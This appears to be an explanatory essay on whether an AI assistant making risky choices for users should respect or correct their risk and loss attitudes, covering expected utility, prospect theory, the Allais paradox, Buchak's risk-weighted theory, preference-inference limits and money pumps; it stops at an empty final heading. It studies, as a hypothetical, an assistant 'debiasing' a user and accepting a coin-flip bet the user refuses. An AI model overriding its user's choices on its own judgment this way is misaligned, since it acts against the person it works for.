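# Should an AI assistant respect or correct a person's attitudes to risk and loss?

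## What are risk and loss attitudes, and why must an assistant take a stand on them?

A risk attitude is a person's readiness to take or refuse a gamble, given the possible payoffs and their probabilities. A loss attitude is the weight a person gives to losing a sum compared with gaining the same sum. Economists and psychologists have measured both for decades, mostly to describe and predict how people choose. These measurements have a second use when people let AI assistants choose among risky options for them.

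Suppose someone offers a user a bet on a fair coin flip. The user would win $150 on heads and lose $100 on tails, for an average gain of $25. The user declines, and would decline again tomorrow. The user then delegates such choices to an assistant, which must accept or refuse when the same offer arrives.

An assistant can know what a user wants and how likely each outcome is, and still not know which option the user would choose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50 percent chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, and both know the mediocre one will seat them. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew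 only their tastes and the odds would choose the same restaurant for both, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

Kate is risk averse, which means she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. She is like most participants in the lottery experiments of the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues review. In those experiments, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse, 13 to 29 percent were neutral and 6 to 15 percent sought risk.

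### Expected utility and the bent curve

Expected utility theory is the rule that a gamble is worth the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The x's are the possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities, and the utility function u gives each outcome a number that in some sense represents how much the person values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the theory of how to take suitable means to one's ends.

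If utility equals dollars, the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = +25, declining has an expected utility of 0, and the user ought to accept. An expected utility theorist accounts for the refusal with a concave utility function, on which each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the simplest case in *Risk and Tradeoffs*: someone who would rather have $50 for certain than a coin flip between $0 and $100 must, on this theory, get more utility from the first $50 than from the second. Within expected utility theory, being risk-averse about money is the same thing as getting less utility from each extra dollar.

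Ordinary curvature in the utility function would not lead most people to refuse the $150/$100 flip. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook choice, a person refuses the flip only if everything they own comes to less than $300. With $10,000, they would treat the flip as equivalent to about $24.20 in cash, which is nearly its average payoff. Curvature sharp enough to make most people refuse has strange consequences. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000, as Buchak recounts, that an expected utility maximiser who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

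The same reasoning applies to the coin flip here. Suppose a user has a concave utility function and refuses the flip at every level of wealth. From any starting point, the next $150 adds less utility than the last $100 did, so a dollar at the top of that $250 range is worth less than two thirds as much as one at the bottom. The value of a dollar therefore falls by at least a third with every $250 gained, and all the money the user could ever win is worth less than $750 at the present value of a dollar. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least half with every $250 lost, so losing $600 would take away more utility than any win could add. The user would have to refuse a coin flip that risked $600 to win a billion, which hardly anyone who declines the small bet would do.

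### Cumulative prospect theory, and the coin flip worked through

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wanted a model to describe what people do, whether or not they ought to do it. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) sets out their model, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which departs from expected utility theory in three ways.

People count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and not as levels of total wealth. They also show loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain; the ratio of the two weights is λ. The value function puts both ideas together:

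v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

An exponent α below 1 means that the difference between $0 and $100 matters more than the difference between $1,000 and $1,100, for both gains and losses.

The remaining departure is probability weighting: people give outcomes decision weights that differ from their probabilities. For gains, the 1992 formula turns a probability p into the weight

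w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and losses follow the same formula with a different constant, δ, in place of γ. The curve lies above the true probability when p is small and below it when p is moderate or large. Where a gamble has several possible gains, the formula applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, and the weight of that outcome is the step between neighbouring results. This is what "cumulative" refers to. A coin flip with one gain and one loss needs no such steps.

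Tversky and Kahneman fitted the model to the choices of 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who were each paid a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions of choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median weighting constants were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The weighting shows in the raw answers, where the median student valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and a 95 percent chance of $100 at only $78. So a person who refuses coin flips may well buy lottery tickets, and CPT describes both habits with the same parameter values.

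Now put the user's coin flip through the model with these medians.

- The gain has a basic utility of 150^0.88, or about 82.2.
- The loss, before λ enters, has a basic utility of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. Multiplied by 2.25 it comes to about 129.5.
- An even chance gets a decision weight of about 0.42 on the gain side and about 0.45 on the loss side.
- The flip is therefore worth 0.42 × 82.2 − 0.45 × 129.5, which is about −24 before rounding the weights.

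Declining is worth 0, so the user declines. If we remove λ and the weighting and keep only the basic utilities and the true odds, the flip is worth 0.5 × 82.2 − 0.5 × 57.5, or about +12. An assistant that acted on this "corrected" figure would accept the bet that its user refuses.

Nearly all of the change comes from λ. The value stays at about −24 if true probabilities replace the decision weights and λ remains 2.25, but rises to about +8 if λ is dropped and the weights are kept. Because the exponent is the same for gains and losses, the corrected value is positive whenever the possible gain exceeds the possible loss. An assistant that used this value would accept a coin flip to win $101 or lose $100, and also one to win $101,000 or lose $100,000.

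These medians are a convenient but slightly crude standard. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people directly how large a gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, the median answer was $202. The fitted medians imply about $274, so they overstate the same group's caution on this type of bet. Both figures exceed $150, so the user refuses that amount either way.

Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. At that mean, with the other medians unchanged, the coin flip is worth about −16 and the user still refuses. The user would accept if λ were below about 1.32, and some estimates are that low. Their earlier working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021),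 reports a median of 1.69 and a long tail of high values. It also cites a reanalysis by Walasek and colleagues of raw data from 17 articles, which found an average of only 1.31. An assistant that assumed a λ of 2.25 for everybody would therefore misread a fair number of people.

The other parameters are even less certain. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) gathered 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average curvature for gains equivalent to an exponent of about 0.67, which is much more curved than 0.88. They also confirmed that people respond too weakly to differences in probability. But estimates varied enormously between studies, and the best predictor of a study's result was how the experimenters asked the question. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a user's risk attitude from a short questionnaire.

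### The Allais choices

One might still hope that some cleverly shaped utility function could rescue expected utility theory as a description of people. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that for one common pair of choices none can. In the version that Buchak uses, a person first chooses between these two:

- L1: a 10 percent chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- L2: an 11 percent chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.

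The same person then chooses between another two:

- L3: an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- L4: $1 million for certain.

Most people pick L1 over L2 because the odds are almost the same and the prize is five times as large. Most also pick L4 over L3 because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million.

Let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let the utility of nothing be 0, since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Picking L1 requires 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), so u(5) must be more than 1.1 times u(1). Picking L4 requires u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5). Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5), so u(5) must be less than 1.1 times u(1). No pair of utilities meets both conditions, whatever the shape of the utility function and whatever the person is thinking.

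The pattern breaks the independence axiom, the principle that a component common to two gambles should not affect the choice between them. L3 and L4 both contain an 89 percent chance of $1 million. Replacing that with an 89 percent chance of nothing turns L3 into L1 and L4 into L2. Professional experience does not reliably prevent this pattern. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers at a workshop a similar pair of problems, with prizes that depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, and 53 percent chose the combination that violates independence.

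Probability weighting allows the Allais pattern because it gives unusual weight to the last step to certainty. With the 1992 constant of 0.61, going from a 99 percent chance to a 100 percent chance adds about 0.088 to the decision weight, while going from 10 to 11 percent adds about 0.009. (The first figure is rough, since the formula fits best for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent.) With these weights, both choices make sense for anyone who values $5 million at between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. The 1992 exponent can't be used here, however, because it describes stakes of a few hundred dollars. Applied to millions, it would make the larger prize worth about 4.1 times the smaller, far above the 1.47 limit.

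### Three sources of caution

Quite different states of mind can lead to the same refusal, and what an assistant should do depends partly on which one led to it.

The user may value extra money less than the money they already have. Someone whose last $100 is for tomorrow's rent has an urgent use for that money and no comparable use for another $150. They refuse the flip because of what the outcomes are worth to them, and a concave utility function describes this correctly. An assistant that knew about the rent would refuse too, whichever theory it followed.

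Or the user may have a pure risk attitude, one that remains after allowing for how much they value each outcome. Buchak describes Bob, who gets as much from a second $50 as from the first but still prefers a guaranteed $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100, because he wants to be sure of ending up with something. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, makes the same point with the Cookie Monster, who values each extra cookie as much as the last but may still decline to gamble with cookies. Philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes can be rational. Buchak thinks they can, and her theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), lets a person give extra weight to worse or better outcomes.

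The user may also be misjudging the odds. A person who cared only about average winnings would refuse the flip if they took the chance of heads to be below 40 percent, perhaps because they distrusted the coin. This mistake is easy to confuse with probability weighting, since in both cases the gain counts for less than its true probability warrants. But someone who weights probabilities can know that the coin is fair and still give the even chance of winning a weight of only 0.42. Buchak insists that, in her own theory, the function that expresses an attitude to risk does not measure how likely the person thinks things are to go well. Evidence about the coin would correct a false belief, but it would not change the choices of Bob or the tenant with the rent to pay. It is hard to identify the cause from choices alone, as Clatterbuck and colleagues concede in the case of weighting and errors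 in reasoning about probability.

Loss aversion does not belong to any one of these by definition. A λ of 2.25 means that losses count for more in the user's choices, but it doesn't show why. Thoma considers two readings. The person may genuinely care more about losses than about gains, or describing an outcome as a loss may lead them to give it more weight than their own values warrant. The coin flip comes out at −24 on both readings, but the +12 could plausibly be what the user really wants only if the second is right.

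### Respect or correct

The assistant cannot stay neutral by choosing the option with the best average outcome, because that is itself an attitude to risk, and in this case the user has declined to adopt it. The assistant can either respect the user's attitude or try to correct it.

The assistant can respect the user's attitudes by treating λ and the decision weights as part of how this person wants to deal with risk. It then turns down the coin flip because the user would. This is deference, which means acting for someone according to that person's own risk attitude.

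The assistant can instead correct these attitudes. It then treats λ and the decision weights as errors that keep the user from getting what they want, removes them from the fitted model (called debiasing), and accepts the coin flip because of the +12. Thoma uses the term "means paternalism" for the general policy of overriding a user's choice of means (here, refusing the bet) to serve the user's own ends.

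## Does a model that predicts a person's choices also show what the person values?

An assistant can use a fitted model such as cumulative prospect theory in two ways. It can predict what the user will do, and then it doesn't matter what the loss-aversion parameter λ stands for as long as the predictions are accurate. Or it can infer from the user's choices what the user was trying to get, and then try to get the user more of it. The second use requires deciding which parts of the model represent the user's values and which represent mistakes in pursuing them.

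Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that researchers in machine learning and economics work with the same distinction. Imitation learning copies a person's decision rule from examples without assuming that the person chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function, a score for outcomes or actions, that the person was trying to maximise, so it has to assume something about how the person pursues it. Economists make this assumption because they want to judge whether a new policy would leave people better off, which they can't do from a copied decision rule.

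A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still be wrong about what the person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow is very likely to be right, but its prediction is a poor guide to what an assistant should buy for them.

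### Working backwards from biased choices

Most earlier methods for inferring values from choices treated bad choices as random noise around good ones. Evans and colleagues instead inferred values using a model of the person that included specific biases, and much of the later work on biased choosers builds on this approach.

Their simulated person walks around a small map looking for lunch and gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand. A naive walker sets out for the vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The algorithm considers many possible walkers, each with their own tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and scores them by Bayes' rule:

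P(walker | actions) ∝ P(actions | walker) × P(walker)

In one test the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The algorithm put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, 54 percent of whom judged that the walker preferred the café. This majority agreed with the algorithm, but only narrowly, and the researchers wanted a better standard than other people's guesses.

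The inference works because the model was built to treat impatience as part of how a person plans, not part of what they value. There is some justification for this, since a walker who makes a detour to avoid a donut shop seems to be in conflict with their later self. The user who refuses the coin flip shows no such conflict, because they refuse it today and tomorrow and do nothing to make themselves accept.

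### Two accounts of one refusal

This example uses only loss aversion, with a λ of 2.25, and leaves out probability weighting and the curve in the value function to keep the arithmetic simple. Thoma's two readings of loss aversion then give two explanations for why the user refuses the flip.

- **Loss as bias.** The user values every dollar equally, won or lost. When deciding, they mistakenly multiply losses by 2.25.
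- **Loss as value.** Losing $100 really is as bad for this user as winning $225 is good. When deciding, they average the outcomes correctly.

On both accounts, the user acts on a value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 225 = −37.5 and so refuses the flip. The accounts also make the same prediction about every other bet. For example, both predict that the user will accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible gain is above $225. Observing the user's choices on a thousand more coin flips at different stakes would give a very precise estimate of λ but would not favour either account. But an assistant that believed the loss-as-bias account would value the original flip at +25 and accept it, while one that believed the loss-as-value account would refuse.

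The same equivalence appears in research that classifies loss aversion as irrational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate loss aversion, which they call "Prospect Bias", by passing each reward through a function that inflates losses. They point out that this is equivalent to planning correctly with the transformed rewards. The simulated person counts as biased only because the researchers specified the original rewards beforehand.

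### Why behaviour cannot settle it, and simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The behaviour is a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation. An explanation of the person is a pair (p, R) for which

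p(R) = π

Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. In their one-line proof, they choose the planner that ignores R and always outputs π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so observing more choices can't help identify R. Because R scores actions in situations, and not just sums of money, it can fit even the Allais choices, which no utility function over money can. For example, R may give a high score to taking a sure million when one is on offer.

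Scientists face too many possible explanations all the time and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some of the shortest are absurd. Applied to the coin flip, three of them would be:

- The user wants nothing at all and refuses out of fixed habit.
- The user wants exactly to do whatever they do, so refusing scores 1 and accepting scores 0.
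- The user hates doing whatever they do and always picks the worst option by their own lights.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three explanations contain only that and a few extra lines of code, so no other explanation can be much shorter. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation, but this claim is a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language. A related result doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it receives leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The explanation that a user wants money and handles it fairly well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the user wants to be poor and is very bad at becoming poor.

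An assistant's designers can reasonably rule out such explanations, but that still leaves both accounts of loss aversion. Neither is absurd, and neither is noticeably simpler, because each contains the number 2.25 once and they differ only in where the number appears.

### What an added assumption can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that don't come from the observations. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Researchers have tried several such assumptions.

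One assumption is that people choose close to optimally. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested it with simulated people moving around a grid. A neural network had to learn both how each person planned and what rewards they were seeking. One simulated person was overconfident and overestimated the chance of each move's most likely result. When the network started from the assumption that this person was near-optimal, it predicted 63.7 percent of their moves on new grids, and someone who planned with the rewards it inferred would get 86.7 percent of the best possible score. When it started without that assumption, it predicted 72.8 percent of the moves but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, since planning with its inferred rewards would get only 2.6 percent of the best score.

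For the coin flip, however, the assumption that the user chooses near-optimally determines which account the algorithm selects. The user makes no mistakes on the loss-as-value account, so an algorithm that favors explanations with few mistakes will select that one. An assistant using this algorithm would defer to the user because its designers built in the assumption that users choose well.

Shah and colleagues also tried giving the algorithm the person's rewards on some tasks, so that it could learn the bias there and correct for it on others. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) develops this approach, which works well when somebody knows the rewards. For loss aversion, somebody would have to know how much losing $100 matters to the user in at least some bets, which is the point in dispute. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because recording real people's "true" rewards would require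 assumptions about those people's biases.

Their simulations also show that the algorithm's inferences can be worse than its starting guess when it assumes that a systematically biased person makes only random errors. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. This is encouraging if we already know that loss aversion is a bias, but it doesn't help to establish that.

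An observer could also look at how the person arrives at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand. She may want Bob's money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his hand is better. If Alice were a program, her code might show which explanation is right. To learn this from a human brain, the observer must first know what the brain's parts represent.

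Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study whether an assistant could find out by experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* models a user who chooses among slot machines and may misperceive the results. Suppose the user fails to register one win in five. A machine that pays out half the time then looks to them like one that pays out 40 percent of the time, and they play exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 40 percent. An observer who sees just the user's actions can only guess which of the two they are watching. Some biases show up if the observer can force a run of losses. An unbiased user abandons the machine, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a favourite, keeps playing. But the test can't identify the user who only misses some wins, because that user registers losses correctly.

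A fixed λ doesn't depend on what the user believes, so it seems closer to the case where the experiment fails. The comparison is loose, though, because the user who refuses the coin flip may not be wrong about anything, while the slot-machine user is wrong about what happened.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume instead that people start out choosing badly and improve with practice. They prove that, under this assumption, some methods can infer a person's preferences in some cases, but no method can in others. Caution would then look like an error if it faded with experience and like a value if it lasted. That is a substantial claim about people, since someone who has smoked for thirty years might still regard smoking as a mistake.

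Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that economists who correct choices for bias also have to decide which conditions disqualify a choice or how much information is enough, and that preferences don't supply the answer. AI researchers often leave these judgments unstated. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

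### Showing an agent or telling it

A user can also tell the assistant how they feel about risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether this works better than letting the assistant see past choices. They recruited American adults online. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. In a second part, the subjects made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents'. Any of these sets of choices could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a financial reason to write clearly and choose sincerely. The researchers removed subjects who had written useless instructions or pasted text into them, which left 267.

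For each subject, the researchers built two agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agent that saw the 13 earlier choices matched 74 percent of the later ones, and the agent that saw only the written instructions matched 71 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. An agent that knew nothing about the subject matched 65 percent, so seeing the past choices raised the match rate by about nine points and seeing the instructions raised it by about six.

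Two choices were enough to match the result from the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to produce Allais-type reversals. Two choices from easy questions, which nearly everyone answers alike, brought the agent only to 68 percent.

Ellis and Huang think that people struggle to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, using each subject's 13 choices, the match rate rose to 73 percent. This partly supports their explanation, but instructions based on someone's choices would almost certainly predict similar choices fairly well anyway.

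The gap between the two agents was widest among people whose choices violated expected utility theory most often. Each subject could show up to four Allais-type reversals. The agents did about equally well for subjects who showed none, but each additional reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Perhaps people with more reversals have more to explain, since they would have to describe how they treat probabilities as well as how they value money.

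Subjects were poor judges of which agent suited them. They had to hand their decisions to one of the two, and where the agents differed in accuracy, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. The main results held when the researchers replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when the models had both kinds of information and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 percent.

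All of these figures are match rates, which are a good measure of an agent only if it ought to do what the person would have done. If a subject shows the Allais pattern and would be glad to have it corrected, an agent that corrected it would serve the subject better but score worse. Similarly, an agent that accepted the $150/$100 coin flip for a user who refuses it would be marked wrong, whichever account of the refusal is true. The three-point gap also doesn't show that the written instructions were a worse statement of what people value, because some subjects may have described how they want to choose and then failed to choose that way. Finding out would take an experiment in which people review their own choices.

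Ellis and Huang's benchmark shows that a match rate is weak evidence of what a person values. They fitted an ordinary expected utility model to each subject's first 13 choices, and it matched 75 percent of the later ones, which was not statistically different from Claude's rate. Cumulative prospect theory gave similar results. An assistant that debiased its users would leave the expected utility model unchanged but remove λ (loss aversion) and the decision weights from cumulative prospect theory, so it could give the same person opposite advice depending on which model it used.

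## Is maximising expected utility the only rational way to take risks?

Debiasing a fitted model leaves an expected utility maximiser, so debiasing helps the user only if rational people maximise expected utility. Philosophers have argued about this since Allais published his pair of choices.

### The case for the independence axiom

Most defences of expected utility theory rest on its axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions. Completeness means that the person can rank any two gambles, and transitivity means that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no probability could offset them. The remaining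 condition is independence, and it is the one that Buchak gives up:

A ≽ B if and only if {A, p; C, 1 − p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1 − p}

Here ≽ means "at least as good as", p is any probability above 0, and {A, p; C, 1 − p} is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. C is the common component that should not affect the choice.

The statistician Leonard Savage put the same idea in terms of events, as the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same results whenever an event fails to happen, a person's preference between them should depend only on what follows if the event does happen. The Allais choices show the principle at work when a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

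| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The lotteries in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical. So anyone who takes L1 over L2 should take L3 over L4.

*Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed's review of Buchak's book of the same name, gives what is probably the best argument for the principle. Suppose you are choosing between L3 and L4, and somebody offers to tell you whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, you would rather have L3, since you would take L1 over L2. If it isn't, you don't care which you have. You would be happy with L3 whichever answer you got, so it seems you should take it now without asking. In a simpler case from the same review, you prefer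 lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y and must choose between two bets. One gives you X on heads, the other gives you Y on heads, and both give the same thing on tails. It seems obvious that you should take the bet with X, whatever the bets give on tails, but Buchak's theory allows a rational person to choose the other one.

Buchak accepts only the weaker principle that one option beats another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. The Allais choices don't violate this principle. L4 is better on ticket 1 and L3 is better on tickets 2 to 11, so the principle favours neither. The argument for L3 depends on treating the first eleven tickets as a block, and a cautious person may object that this hides the one ticket they are worried about. Ahmed thinks that any good reason for accepting the weak principle is also a reason for accepting the strong one. The coin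 and the two lottery tickets make that hard to deny, but so far this is a clash of intuitions, and defenders of independence have looked for cases in which a person who violates it suffers definite harm.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's REU keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a risk function, r, which determines how much an uncertain improvement counts. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which is the least the person will get, and works upwards:

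REU = u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The outcomes run from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), and each q is the probability of doing at least as well as that outcome. The function r goes from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula equals expected utility, so Buchak permits everything the orthodox theory permits.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job of utility 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up guarantees at least 1, with an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 percent chance of a further 2 and a 1 percent chance of another 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's. With r(p) = p², each improvement gets a weight lower than its probability, and the start-up scores only 3.10. With r(p) = √p, it scores 4.88, well above the stable job.

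If r(p) = p², a gamble's score is the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

Now take the Allais choices, with this risk function and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

- L4, the sure million, scores 1.
- L3 scores 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- L1 scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.
- L2 scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.

This person takes L4 and L1, as most people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would also take L1, but would choose L3 over L4 because L3 has an expected utility of 1.09. As with probability weighting, the difference comes from the last step to certainty. Going from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.0199 to r, compared with 0.0021 for going from 10 to 11 percent.

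With r(p) = p², the example produces the common pattern only if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. Someone who valued every dollar equally would take L3 despite this much caution, so the pattern also requires ordinary curvature in the utility function.

A person can refuse the $150/$100 coin flip without having a curved utility function. If utility equals dollars, the flip's value to the user is −100 + 0.5² × 250 = −37.5, so the user refuses it. Anyone else with the same utility function refuses it if their r(0.5) is below 0.4.

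### Neither a belief nor a desire

*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), a paper critical of Buchak, reproduces her view that r measures "how an agent structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". On this view, r is neither a belief about how likely things are to go well, which we try to fit to the world, nor a desire, which we try to make the world fit. If r were a desire, it should already be in the utility function.

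Nate and Kate differ in how far they favour being sure of something decent over possibly getting something very good. Expected utility theory answers this question too, by weighting every outcome by its probability, but Buchak thinks people may answer it for themselves. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains why this still counts as reasoning about means and ends. Any improvement in any possible outcome must count in a gamble's favour, but pursuing an end doesn't require it to count in exact proportion to its probability. Easwaran goes further than Buchak and shows that r can put infinite weight on the worst outcome while every improvement still counts.

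In *On Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Armendt asks why each person should have just one r. The theory lets people choose any attitude to risk, but then requires them to apply it both to a bet worth about $100 and to a gamble between a wonderful life and death by torture. He compares this to a law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, provided they always depart from it in the same way. Buchak's formal results show that having a single r is consistent, but not that rationality requires it. If an assistant has seen its user decline small bets, the theory implies that it should apply the r inferred from those bets to the user's pension, yet the requirement of a single r is the part of the theory with the least argument behind it.

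### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person worse off for certain, even though they willingly accept each one. In *Risk and Rationality*, another review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) describes two money pumps that exploit violations of the sure-thing principle. The Allais tickets can illustrate both.

Suppose a bookie adds one dollar to L3's prize on tickets 12 to 100. The person with r(p) = p² still prefers L4 and takes it. The bookie then reveals whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, L3 offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for L4. If it isn't, L3 pays a dollar more than L4. Either way, the person will pay ten cents to swap to L3, which they could have had for free at the start.

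This works only on someone who never looks ahead. Buchak agrees that such a person is irrational. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* calls that person a "naive" chooser and describes two better ways to choose over time. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will later want and plans around it. A resolute chooser makes a plan and sticks to it.

The other money pump works against sophisticated choosers. Ahmed imagines Alice and Bob, who both prefer L4 to L3 at the start. Alice maximises expected utility, so no news about the ticket would make her switch to L3. Bob maximises REU and knows that he will switch if he hears that the ticket is among the first eleven. By his current preferences that would be a mistake, so he pays a dollar not to be told. Anyone could have foreseen that Alice would get $1 million and Bob $999,999.

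Buchak replies that Bob did as well as he could. He would have done better to hear the news for free and keep L4, but that sequence was never available to him, because at the start he could not control his later choice, and by the time he made it he could not change the earlier one. On this view, a person's earlier and later selves are like two players in a game that turns out badly for both, even though neither made a mistake. People who see a person as a single agent extended through time should choose resolutely, in which case Bob hears the news, keeps L4 and loses nothing.

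Ahmed doesn't accept that the better sequence was unavailable, because Bob would keep L4 if he wanted to, and that is normally enough for an option to be open to someone. He compares Bob with Charlie, who would like one glass of wine but drinks none, because he would want a second after the first. We would usually say that Charlie misses out because of weakness of will. Briggs makes a similar point. Buchak concedes that anyone who combines sophisticated choice with the view that losing out over time in this way is irrational must reject REU, but she thinks those two positions don't fit together well.

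I think the concession is less costly than it looks for decisions that people delegate.

 

Ahmed cites the philosopher John Broome's objection that people generally can't choose resolutely, because when the time comes they do what they then prefer. But a user can give an assistant the plan before the news arrives, and the assistant can keep L4 because the user instructed it to.

Another argument concerns bets held at the same time. Suppose someone offers the user the $150/$100 flip on heads and then the same bet on tails, on the same toss. With r(p) = p², each bet alone scores −37.5, so a user who judged them separately would refuse both and give up a guaranteed $50. Briggs describes the opposite case, in which a risk seeker accepts two bets that together guarantee a loss. Buchak replies that REU never recommends this to someone who sees both bets, because the value of a bet depends on what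 else the person holds. For someone who already has the bet on heads, adding the bet on tails removes all the risk.

This reply is sound, but it means that a gamble no longer has a fixed value that carries over from one decision to the next. Doody gives an example in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, an even chance of $250 is worth $62.50, so the person should be equally happy with the gamble or $62.50 in cash. Yet tossing a coin to choose between them is worth only about $47 to that person, even though most of us would regard a coin toss as a reasonable way to break a tie.

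### Averages and estimates

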